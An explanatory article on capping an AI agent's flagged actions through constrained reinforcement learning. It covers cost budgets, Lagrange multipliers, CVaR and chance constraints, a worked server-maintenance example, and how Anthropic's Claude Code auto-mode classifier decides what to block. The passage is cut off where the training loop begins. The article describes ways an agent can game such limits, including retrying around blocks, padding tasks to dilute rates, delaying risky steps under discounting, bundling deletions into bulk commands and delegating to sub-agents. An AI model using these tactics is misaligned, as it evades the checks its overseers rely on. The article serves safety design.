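# Capping how often an AI system takes flagged actions: constrained optimisation with a cost budget

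## What a cost budget is and why it is used

A cost budget is a limit on how often an AI system takes actions that might be risky. During training, the system learns to do its job as well as it can while keeping the average number of these actions per job at or below a number the developers chose beforehand. The technique belongs to constrained reinforcement learning. Researchers developed it mostly on control problems and simulated robots, and have since applied it to language models.

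Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to choose actions that led to higher reward. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that assigns probabilities to the available actions, so the same situation can lead to different choices. A *task* is one complete run (most papers say "episode"), and the *return* is the total reward earned in one task. The only aim of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest average return.

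A cost budget requires a second score, which is based on the output of a *detector*. The detector can be a simple rule, such as "flag any command that deletes files", or a trained classifier. It checks every action and flags those that look risky. In the simplest scheme, each flagged action has a *cost* of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, so the cost of a task is the number of flagged actions in it. The *budget*, written d, is the largest cost per task that the developers will accept. It applies to the average across tasks unless the developers specify otherwise.

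### The formal model

The usual mathematical description of such a system is a Markov decision process: the states it can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total. Write R for the return of a task and C for its cost, that is, the sum of the costs of all its steps. The problem is then:

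maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d

E stands for the average over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's own choices. The condition rules out every policy whose average cost is above d, however high its return. The remaining policies, called feasible, are compared by return alone. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used this formula in their experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and ranked every trained agent within the limit above every agent outside it.

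Many papers include a discount factor in both sums, a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With a factor of 0.99, a flagged action a hundred steps into the task weighs only about 0.37 as much as one at the start, so the total is no longer the number of flagged actions. Ray and colleagues left both sums undiscounted. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts only the reward, which also avoids the problem. The model allows several kinds of cost, each with its own limit, but a single count is enough for most of what follows.

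### Where the idea came from

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman, whose 1999 book on the subject is still the standard reference. Three years before the book, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), in *Mathematics of Operations Research*, had already treated the problem of maximising one total reward under limits on several others. The typical application in those years was a controller that had to balance competing goals, such as throughput and delay in a queue. When the number of states is moderate and their behaviour is known, linear programming solves such problems exactly.

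A neural network that controls a robot is far too large for that. Researchers had proposed ways round the difficulty in 2007 and 2015, but serious work on constrained problems in deep reinforcement learning began with *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), in which Achiam, Held and colleagues trained networks with thousands of parameters to move simulated robots under cost limits, with a mathematical bound on how far any one update could overshoot the limit. Two years later Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements for systems that learn by trial and error. The definition has hardly changed since, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from Altman's model.

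### Why state a ceiling instead of a penalty

A simpler way to discourage flagged actions is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward each time one occurs. This takes one line of code and needs no new theory, but it is hard to choose the size of the penalty.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot environments, uses a self-driving car to show why a fixed penalty can fail. The car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the developers fix the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, the car learns to drive recklessly because doing so is profitable. In the constrained version, they fix the acceptable collision rate instead, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. Fleet operators may well have a view on how many collisions per thousand trips they would accept, but hardly anyone has one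 on how many units of reward a collision is worth, because the size of a unit depends on how somebody wrote the reward function.

The developers also can't work out the right penalty from the rate they want. Ray and colleagues point out that there is no formula, checkable before training, for turning a safety requirement into the correct trade-off. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may leave the system unable to learn anything.

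In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested how hard it is to guess suitable penalties. In a navigation task like those in video games, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalties, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and trained a separate agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, every agent met the target and many also navigated well. When they added the lava requirement, only 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and still did the task properly. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. They concede that expert knowledge or another search method can make finding suitable penalties somewhat easier.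 The lava result is the most relevant to flagged actions because lava, like a risky shortcut, lies on the way to the goal, while the marker does not.

A similar result comes from outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The fourteen smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, the six largest raised it to 75% or more, and none hit the 70% target. A penalty that adjusted itself during training hit the target in 15 of 20 settings, with an accuracy of 84%, against 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. They acknowledge that a suitable fixed value may well exist between two of the weights they tried. None of these experiments involved an agent using software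 tools, so the figures do not transfer, but the reason behind them does. A penalty weight sets the rate at which training trades reward against risk, and the resulting level of risk is known only after a full training run.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit helps accountability, because outsiders can check it and anyone who loosens it has to change a visible number. This argument doesn't seem to me to depend on any particular technology.

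 Lowering a penalty weight loosens the requirement just as surely, and it passes for routine tuning.

They also concede that a penalty may be the more natural choice for a quantity that only stands in for the real concern and has no obvious threshold. A count of flagged actions is such a stand-in, since the real concern is harm. The case for a ceiling is therefore stronger when the developers can defend the figure they chose than when they simply picked a round number.

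A fixed penalty rewards every further reduction in flagged actions, down to zero, even when task performance suffers. Under a ceiling, a policy that averages 0.9 flagged actions against a budget of 1 gains nothing by going down to 0.2, so training can focus on the task. Ray and colleagues justify this by saying that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer.

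It is doubtful that flagged actions stop mattering once they fall below the limit. If each one carries the same small chance of damage, going from one to none reduces the risk as much as going from two to one. Ray and colleagues reason similarly when they choose a measure for comparing training runs. They count all costs, including those below the limit, because equal total costs typically mean equal risk. It is safer to read the limit as the developers' decision to accept the remaining risk for the sake of the work it makes possible.

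### Why the ceiling is often above zero

One reason not to set the budget to zero, even when flagged actions are risky, is that detectors raise false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 40 harmless actions in a task, and the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in 50. The task then has 0.8 flagged actions on average. To meet a budget of zero, the agent would have to avoid everything that resembles a risky action, and even that might not be enough. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the formal model assumes at least one policy fits within the limit. A zero budget with a noisy detector can break that assumption.

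The other reason is that the job may require some flagged actions. An agent that has to free space on a full disk must delete something, and a sensible detector will flag deletions. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes in its definition of the CMDP that a policy with a budget above zero may incur some cost in some cases. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for tasks of 1,000 steps, which let their simulated robots touch or enter something forbidden in 2.5% of steps. That setting was for comparing algorithms and is not a judgement about acceptable risk. An average budget is unsuitable for an action that must never happen. Wachi, Shen and Sui reviewed other kinds of limit.

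### An example with two methods

Suppose a maintenance agent looks after a company's servers and can choose between two methods for each task. The careful method is to test every change on a copy first. It is slow, earns a reward of 0.6 and triggers no flags. The fast method is to work directly on the live system. It earns 0.9 and triggers three flags. The budget is one flagged action per task on average.

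Let p be the share of tasks in which the agent uses the fast method. The average cost is 3p and the budget is 1, so p can be at most one third. The average reward is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.6 + 0.3p, which grows with p. The best policy therefore picks the fast method with probability one third and earns 0.7 per task on average. Over 300 tasks, that comes to about 100 fast ones, 300 flagged actions and a total reward of 210. Always using the careful method would earn 180, and always using the fast method would earn 270 with 900 flagged actions.

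The agent needs to choose at random because, if it had to use the same method every time, it could only use the careful one and would leave the whole budget unused. Without constraints, some best policy never randomises, but Roy and colleagues note that this is not true in general once constraints are added. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* shows that with M constraints, some best policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. Here there is one constraint, and the agent needs one extra action, the fast method alongside the careful one.

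No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture. With a penalty w per flagged action, the fast method is worth 0.9 − 3w and the careful one 0.6. The agent therefore always uses the fast method at w = 0.05, where it is worth 0.75, and never at w = 0.15, where it is worth 0.45. It switches at w = 0.1, where the methods tie and every mixture is equally good, including those far over budget. Ramirez and colleagues prove that a similar jump occurs in another small problem. In their problem, unlike this one, no penalty has the right answer among its best solutions, not even the penalty that theory singles out.

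An average budget does not limit the number of flagged actions in any single task. The agent in the example meets its budget of one flagged action per task, but on average a third of its tasks have three and the rest have none. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that a policy can satisfy its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. If three flagged actions in one task can do damage that one cannot, the average obscures the tasks with the greatest risk.

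To put a budget on a real agent, developers first decide which actions to flag and how many to allow. They then train the agent with a penalty for flagged actions, adjusting the penalty until the average number of these actions fits the budget. If the agent is a language model, they have to adapt this procedure. After training, they test whether the agent stays within the limit on new tasks, and they can add a counter that enforces the limit while the agent works. They also have to check whether an agent that stays within its budget does less harm.

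## Deciding which actions count and setting the limit

The constraint E[C] ≤ d limits the expected number of flagged actions, so developers have to define what counts as one before they can choose d. Two teams can both write "one flagged action per task" and mean different things, because only one counts blocked attempts, or because only one treats a script that deletes a thousand files as a single action. In training, the agent learns to keep down the number the developers compute, which may not be the one they had in mind.

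### What to charge for a flag

So far, each flagged action has counted as 1 against the budget. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, add up violations in this way because a sum gives the learning system a finer signal than a yes or no, even though their safety requirement only concerns whether a task has any violation at all. If an agent goes from twelve flagged actions per task to three, the sum falls, but the answer to whether there was a violation is still yes.

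The yes-or-no version assigns a cost of 1 to a task with any flagged action and 0 to a clean one. The average cost is then the share of tasks with a flagged action, which is easy to explain to outsiders. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) score whole runs this way in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, where they train, among other things, a model that plans the path of a simulated car. However, flagged actions after the first add nothing to the cost. In the example of the maintenance agent, the fast method would have a cost of 1 instead of 3, the same as a reckless method with thirty flags. A budget of 1 would also rule nothing out, because no task can have a cost above 1.

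Developers can also weight flags by severity, an option that Belzner and Wirsing mention. Suppose deleting a temporary file has a weight of 1 and altering a live database has a weight of 20. A budget of 20 then allows one database change or twenty file deletions, so it no longer represents a fixed number of actions. Weighting also brings back some of the guesswork that a ceiling was meant to avoid, because somebody has to decide how many file deletions are as serious as one database change. But this guess only compares one risk with another, which the people who run the servers can probably judge.

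### What counts as one action

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In auto mode, a classifier checks its riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this filter, which is applied while the agent works, whereas a cost is applied during training. Anthropic's engineers still had to settle many of the same questions, so their working answers are useful here.

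File reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, since reading changes nothing and people can review edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests, file changes elsewhere and the launch of sub-agents go to the classifier, which applies more than twenty rules. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. They have a few exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. A training budget needs a similar list of exempt actions, and the list should be drawn up carefully because the agent can take an exempt action any number of times without using any of the budget.

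Auto mode counts attempts, and it stops the agent and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Counting attempts is usually better for training too. If only executed actions count toward the budget, an agent that trains behind a good filter uses almost none of it, whatever it attempts. It therefore has no reason to attempt fewer flagged actions, and some will go through when the filter misses them. The number of executed actions is still worth recording as a measure of real exposure.

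Retries need their own rule. When the classifier blocks an action, Anthropic sends the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way instead of working around the block. An agent that submits the same command four more times has made five attempts, and counting all five discourages this persistence. When network software repeats an upload after a lost connection, however, the agent has made only one decision. One workable rule is to count each new decision to act and merge automatic repeats.

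Commands that do many things at once are harder to count. Auto mode treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier judges what the script would do. That is enough for deciding whether to block, because the whole chain either runs or doesn't. Under a limit on the number of actions, though, one command that deletes a thousand files counts as 1, while ten careful deletions count as 10. Training would then push the agent towards bulk commands, which are also harder to stop halfway. The developers can count the number of files affected, or treat bulk deletion as a separate class with a higher weight. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* names mass deletion of files among the actions the classifier looks for, so a detector can be instructed to make this distinction.

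A sub-agent is an agent to which another agent delegates part of its job. If every sub-agent gets its own budget, an agent that starts nine of them has ten budgets instead of one. The count should therefore cover the whole job the user asked for, including any part that runs in a separate session. Anthropic runs its classifier both when the agent delegates work and when the results come back. The check at delegation is necessary because the sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction in place of a user message, so a job that no user requested looks fully authorised to the sub-agent. For the same reason, delegating a risky job should itself be able to trigger a flag that counts against the budget.

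### One budget or several

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use simulated navigation tasks with a shared budget. The cost at each step is the sum of several yes-or-no signals, one for each kind of violation, and a single limit of 25 per task applies to the total. With a shared budget, the agent learns to use its allowance on whichever kind of violation brings in the most reward. That does little harm if all kinds are about equally serious. But if the budget covers both file deletions and searches for other people's passwords, the agent may use all of it on password searches, even though nobody decided that this was acceptable.

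Separate budgets prevent such substitution. Girgis and colleagues used them in a small grid world, where stepping on lava and running low on battery each had a limit of 1%. But too many limits at once can keep an agent from doing its task. Roy and colleagues found that agents in a video-game setting learned to navigate under any one of five requirements. With all five together, the agent met every requirement but stopped reaching its goal. It recovered when the researchers also required it to reach the goal in 99% of tasks. Software agents may behave differently, but the result is a reason to sort twenty detector rules into two or three classes by seriousness and give each class a budget.

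### Indicator costs and readable rates

A cost that is 1 when a step shows some behaviour and 0 otherwise is called an indicator cost. Roy and colleagues recommend restricting costs to this form because the budget then becomes a rate that people can read. Let γ be the discount factor and Z the sum of the weights that it gives to the steps of a task:

Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ

The expected discounted cost equals Z times the probability that a step drawn from the agent's experience, with early steps more likely, shows the behaviour. Dividing both sides of the constraint by Z gives

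share of flagged steps ≤ d / Z

The right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 for any limit that has an effect. A designer who sets it to 0.01 allows at most 1% of steps on lava. In practice, Roy and colleagues drop the weights and take the plain average of the cost over all steps in a batch of experience, so a late step counts as much as an early one.

Multiplying the rate by the length of a task gives the count, so a rate of 0.5% in a 200-step task is one flagged action. If the agent can influence how long a task lasts, it can lower the rate without taking fewer flagged actions. For example, three flagged actions in 60 steps is a rate of 5%, but adding 240 harmless steps brings it down to 1%. An agent can lower a count per task by ending the task early, and Roy and colleagues note that penalties can teach an agent to end a task as soon as possible. For agents that use software tools, the count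 seems the better choice because giving up early lowers the reward, while a few hundred needless file reads may go undetected.

### Four kinds of limit

Limiting the average is only one way to cap the count. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations. Some limit an expected value, while others must hold with probability 1. They note that constraints of the second kind usually give more safety and less reward. Four kinds of limit are enough for flagged actions, and the table shows how much they differ for the maintenance agent. Its careful method earns 0.6 with no flags, its fast method earns 0.9 with three flags, and the limit is 1 in every row.

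| Kind of limit | Condition | Largest share of fast tasks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[C] ≤ 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.70 |
| Probability | P(C > 1) ≤ 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 0.615 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 1 | 1 in 30 | 0.61 |
| Every task | P(C ≤ 1) = 1 | none | 0.60 |

A probability limit, also called a chance constraint, caps the share of tasks that go over the budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) writes it as P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the share of tasks that the developers allow to go over. With δ at 5%, the agent can use the fast method in one task out of twenty, which earns an average of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615. The limit doesn't depend on how far those tasks go over. If the fast method triggered 300 flags instead of three, the same policy would still meet the limit, even though it would average 15 flagged actions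 per task.

Belzner and Wirsing add a second number to this kind of limit, which is how confident developers must be that the policy meets it. They first treat every possible rate of clean tasks as equally likely, then update this belief after each task. Under their formula, it takes 58 clean tasks in a row to reach 95% confidence that at least 95% of tasks are clean.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst tasks, such as the worst 10%, so it accounts for the size of the excess. Tetteh and Fleming illustrate it with a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 tasks and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within their budget of 25, but the CVaR of the worst 10% is 100. For the maintenance agent, let p be the share of fast tasks. If p is below 10%, the worst tenth contains all the fast tasks and some careful ones, and its average cost is 3p / 0.1 = 30p. Keeping that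 at or below 1 requires p ≤ 1/30, and the reward is 0.61.

For training it helps to write CVaR without sorting the tasks. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use a standard form which, for costs, is

CVaR_β(C) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / β }

where β is the share of tasks in the tail. The expectation is the average amount by which tasks exceed a threshold t, and a learning algorithm can estimate it from samples. In the example the minimum is at t = 0 and gives 3p / 0.1 again.

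Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to single steps instead of whole tasks. If each step counts as 1 if flagged and 0 otherwise, the CVaR over steps is the share of flagged steps divided by β, as long as that share is below β. Capping it is therefore the same as putting a smaller cap on the average. Thirty flags in one task count the same as one flag in each of thirty tasks of equal length. To catch a task with many flags, developers have to apply CVaR to task totals.

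A CVaR limit implies two of the other kinds of limit, but it doesn't cap the cost of each individual task. If the worst 10% of tasks have an average cost of at most 1, then the average over all tasks is also at most 1, and at most 10% of tasks can have a cost above 1.

Only the every-task limit forbids that, and *Saute RL* (2022) describes it as much stronger than the average and CVaR versions. Wachi and colleagues show that it amounts to requiring, at each step, that the next action use up no more than what remains of the budget. An agent with a budget of three that has already taken two flagged actions can take one more. The agent has to track its running total to follow this rule, which isn't necessary under an average limit. Probability limits can also require this kind of memory, and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* lets the policy depend on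 the history so far as well as the current state.

How much reward the agent loses under the strictest limit, which applies to every task, depends on whether it can stop when it reaches the limit. It can stop in a small problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), where the every-task limit makes results predictable without lowering the average reward. Each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and the agent can finish by going right. Under an every-task limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so each task has exactly five units of both. Under an average limit of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It also averages five units of both, but a sixth of its tasks have no damage, about a third have more than five units, and 16% have ten or more.

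The maintenance agent loses reward under a maximum of 1 flagged action per task, because its fast method takes three and is therefore excluded. Developers can combine limits in such a case. With an average limit of 1 per task and a maximum of 3 in any task, the agent keeps its reward of 0.70. The maximum also excludes any new method that takes thirty flagged actions, even if the agent would use it rarely enough to meet the average limit.

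### What an average does promise about single tasks

An average limit is not silent about single tasks. If a share s of all tasks each have at least k flagged actions, those tasks alone contribute s × k to the average, so s can't exceed the average divided by k. This is Markov's inequality, and it holds for any cost that is never negative:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k

If the average is one flagged action per task, at most a third of tasks can have three or more, and the maintenance agent reaches that bound exactly. At most a tenth can have ten or more, and at most a hundredth can have a hundred or more. This average doesn't limit the share of tasks with at least one flagged action, since an agent can take one in every task and still be within budget.

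Developers can also use the inequality to choose a budget. If they want no more than 5% of tasks to contain any flagged action, an average budget of 0.05 flagged actions per task guarantees it. Wachi and colleagues prove the same result by showing that the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at each step, which equals the expected number of violations. This budget can be stricter than necessary. It lets the maintenance agent use the fast method in only one task out of sixty, for a reward of 0.605, while a direct 5% limit would allow one in twenty. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply a probability limit without being equivalent to it.

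### How discounting hides late actions

All these calculations use the plain count of flagged actions, but many training algorithms discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a flagged action counts as 0.13 at step 200 and less than 0.007 at step 500. A discounted budget of 1 therefore allows one flagged action at the start, seven at step 200 or 152 at step 500. An agent that can choose when to do the risky part of a job lowers its measured cost by doing it later. Coding agents often work for hundreds of steps, and some risky actions, such as releasing the finished software, come late anyway.

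Discounting also weakens the guarantee from Markov's inequality. Ensuring that at most 5% of 200-step tasks contain a flagged action would require a discounted budget of 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.007, because a flag might come at the last step, where it counts for only about 0.13.

Some discounting can help keep training numerically stable. Roy and colleagues use a discount factor for this reason when training the part of the learning system that predicts future costs, but they check the constraint against the unweighted average. Tetteh and Fleming similarly use discounted targets in training and plain totals in evaluation. Whatever the algorithm does internally, developers should compare the undiscounted figure with d.

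### From one task to a million

A budget per task is a rate, so the total number of flagged actions it allows grows with use. An average of 0.001 flagged actions per task comes to 1,000 in a million tasks. If no task has more than one flag and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one flagged action in the first 1,000 tasks is 63%. A company that wants to keep the yearly total constant while use grows tenfold has to divide the budget d by ten and probably retrain the system. It therefore makes sense to record the expected number of tasks next to the budget.

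An average limit works well for controlling such a total when tasks are independent. With a million independent tasks averaging 0.001 flagged actions each, the total will rarely be more than about 60 away from 1,000. But if an update to a widely used tool causes the same mistake in every session, the system can take thousands of flagged actions in one afternoon, and the average measured in training is a poor guide to that day's total.

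### Where the number comes from

One way to choose d is to measure what the agent does without a limit. Roy and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues, in their 2020 work on simulated robots, first trained an unconstrained agent to learn the typical range of costs and then picked limits within that range. For agents already in use, logs can provide a starting point. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports one team's finding that roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action. If a task costs 1 when it includes any blocked action and 0 otherwise, the baseline is about 0.10, and the team could aim for 0.05. If the cost is the number of blocked actions, the team knows only that its average was at least about 0.1, because a transcript with a block may contain one or a dozen.

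A baseline shows what is normal for the agent, which may be far more than anyone should accept. The other way is to start from the harm that the developers are prepared to tolerate. Let N be the number of tasks in a period, q the probability that a flagged action leads to an incident, and H the largest acceptable number of incidents. Then

d = H / (N × q)

Suppose the maintenance agent does 10,000 tasks a month, one flagged action in 500 causes an outage, and the company can accept two outages a month. The budget is 2 / (10,000 × 0.002) = 0.1, or one flagged action per ten tasks. The least reliable input is q, the fraction of flagged actions that cause an outage (0.002 here). Training may change which flagged actions the agent takes, and those that remain may be more dangerous than those it gave up.

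In practice, false alarms limit how low either figure can be set. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a task with 250 harmless actions has one false flag on average, ten times the budget just calculated. Raising d by 1 to allow for false alarms would undermine the calculated limit, because an agent that learns to avoid them can use the extra allowance for actions that really are risky. It is better to improve the detector or shorten the list of flagged actions.

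### What a budget of zero does to training

Costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if every task costs zero. Setting d = 0 therefore turns the average limit into the every-task limit, which is much stricter than an average limit of 0.01, even though the two numbers are close.

A budget of zero also interferes with the way training usually works. The algorithm raises the penalty on flagged actions when their average frequency is above the budget and lowers it when the average is below. The average can't be below zero, so the penalty never falls. Every flagged action raises it further, including false alarms and the occasional risky choice an agent makes while exploring.

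For 7.5 million steps, Roy and colleagues imposed an impossible constraint, that a game character never touch the ground. The penalty weight kept rising, the network that predicts future returns diverged, and performance collapsed. Training remained stable when they rescaled the penalty weights and the weight on the main reward so that they always added up to one. A zero budget can also be impossible to meet if the detector is noisy.

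A limit of zero also leaves a gap in the theory. Proofs that penalising violations leads to the best permitted policy often assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to be strictly below the limit. Lee and colleagues rely on it too. No policy can take fewer than zero flagged actions, so a limit of zero never satisfies the condition. The method may still work, but these proofs don't guarantee it.

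Girgis and colleagues set their limits at 1% even where they wanted near-perfect compliance. In the driving experiment, they compared this with a stricter scheme that gave a run zero reward if it broke any of the main traffic rules. On ordinary scenes, the model scored 0.65 out of 1 before reinforcement learning, 0.61 after training with the strict scheme and 0.77 with the 1% limits. On a harder set of scenes, the scores were 0.44, 0.38 and 0.52. They argue that the strict scheme gives zero reward both to a run with one violation and to a run with several, so the model can't learn that the first is better. The strict scheme changed the reward rather than setting a budget of zero, but it too required perfect compliance from the start. If an action must never happen, it is better to remove it from the agent's options and keep the budget for actions that are sometimes worth the risk.

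## Training with a Lagrange multiplier, step by step

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, but a budget is a condition to be met. Developers therefore usually convert the budget into a penalty on flagged actions, and the training procedure sets the size of the penalty. This penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ.

### From a limit to a price

Write J_R for a policy's average return and J_C for its average cost, the quantities that appeared earlier as E[R] and E[C]. The Lagrangian combines them into one expression:

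L = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

A policy over budget loses λ for each unit of excess, and a policy under budget gains λ for each unit it leaves unused.

Finding the best policy within the budget, as in the original problem, is the same as finding the policy that does best against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_R.

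Training reverses the order, so that λ comes first and the policy responds to it:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over policies of J_R − λ(J_C − d)

This order is useful because the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent only has to maximise its return with the reward at each step reduced by λ times the cost. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) calls this reduced reward the penalised reward, and any standard algorithm can use it.

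Choosing λ before the policy, instead of after it, can raise the answer but never lower it, because the policy can then be chosen to suit λ. The difference between the two answers is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, searching for the right λ gives the true value of the constrained problem.

The maintenance agent shows how this works. If it uses the fast method in a share p of its tasks, then

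L = 0.6 + 0.3p − λ(3p − 1)

As with a fixed penalty, the best response switches from always fast to never fast at λ = 0.1. With the best response, L is 0.9 − 2λ below that value and 0.6 + λ above it, so its minimum is 0.7, at λ = 0.1. The best average reward within the budget is also 0.7, so there is no gap. If the agent had to use the same method every time, its best average reward within the budget would be only 0.6, while the reversed problem would still give 0.7, a gap of 0.1.

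### What the price measures

At the solution, λ is the extra reward from one more unit of budget. With a budget d between 0 and 3, the maintenance agent can use the fast method in a share d/3 of its tasks and earn a reward of 0.6 + 0.1d. Allowing one more flagged action per task therefore adds 0.1 to the reward, which equals λ. With a budget above 3, the agent already uses the fast method every time, so more budget adds no reward and λ is zero.

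Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same quantity as the slope of a curve showing the best achievable return at each level of cost. Where the curve is steep, tightening the limit greatly reduces the return. They traced such curves for eight simulated-robot tasks by training with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and found that the slope varied within tasks as well as between them. A multiplier that suits a limit of 10 may therefore be wrong for a limit of 25 on the same task.

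If λ settles at zero during training, that suggests the agent would have stayed within the limit anyway. If it settles at 0.1, developers can ask whether one fewer flagged action per task is worth giving up 0.1 of reward, which for the maintenance agent is a sixth of what the careful method earns.

### What the theory guarantees

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for a general class of policies if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy is strictly inside the budget (Slater's condition). The main step in the proof is that for any two policies, there is a third whose average return and average cost both lie a chosen fraction of the way between theirs. The curve of best return against budget therefore never bulges downwards, so a straight line can touch it from above at every point. The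 slope of that line is the Lagrange multiplier. Without randomisation, an agent can have a curve that stays at 0.6 until it jumps to 0.9 at a budget of 3, and no straight line can touch that curve from above at a budget of 1.

Slater's condition also puts an upper limit on the optimal multiplier λ. At the optimal λ, no policy of the maintenance agent has an L above 0.7. The careful method gets no flags, so with a budget of 1 its L is 0.6 + λ, and the optimal λ can't be more than 0.1. With a budget of zero, Slater's condition fails. The careful method's L is then 0.6 for any λ, so every λ from 0.1 upwards is optimal.

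The zero gap depends on having a single environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a nonzero gap, where the probabilities of moving between states are only known to lie in a range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Developers who want a cap to hold under every plausible version of a software environment therefore can't rely on the result of Paternain and colleagues.

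Even with no duality gap, training has to find the right λ. According to Spoor and colleagues, Vivek Borkar showed in 2005 that small steps in the direction of the violation lead λ to its optimal value, as long as the policy and the estimates of its value change on a faster time scale than λ. If the policy has time to adapt to each change in λ, the cost that developers measure reflects the current λ, not an earlier one.

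Tessler and colleagues state this as conditions on the step sizes. The steps for the policy and for the multiplier must each add up to infinity, so that training can cover any distance. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that random errors die out. The multiplier step divided by the policy step must shrink to zero. Steps of 1/k⁰·⁶ for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier at update k meet all three conditions. They prove that training then converges to a local solution, one that small changes can't improve. This solution is guaranteed to be within the budget only if every local minimum of the average cost is. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) has a similar result, convergence to a locally optimal policy, for limits on the share of tasks that go over budget.

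Several of these assumptions fail for large neural networks. Paternain and colleagues assume that, for any value of the multiplier, training finds a policy close to the best one. Nobody can check this for an agent that takes hundreds of steps per task. The condition on local minima is just as doubtful. Suppose an agent has settled into a routine with two flagged actions per task, and every small change to the routine adds a third. Raising the multiplier then doesn't change the routine, even though a very different one would have no flagged actions. Many implementations also keep the multiplier's step size constant instead of shrinking it.

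The policy network also has to be able to represent the right policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss from an imperfect representation is proportional to its error. They tested this in a grid world where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with a probability of 99%. Coarser representations had larger gaps, and with a very coarse one the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. They acknowledge that networks in this field usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, which isn't enough to represent every policy. A language model is less limited in this respect because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. But Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) note in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that finding its best parameters is still a non-concave problem, so training can end at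 a local solution.

In practice, the method can still come close to meeting the limit. When Tessler and colleagues set a 25% limit on average motor torque for six simulated robots, three finished slightly above it, the highest at 26.7%.

### The training loop

In code, the method adds only a few lines to an ordinary training program. One round goes as follows:

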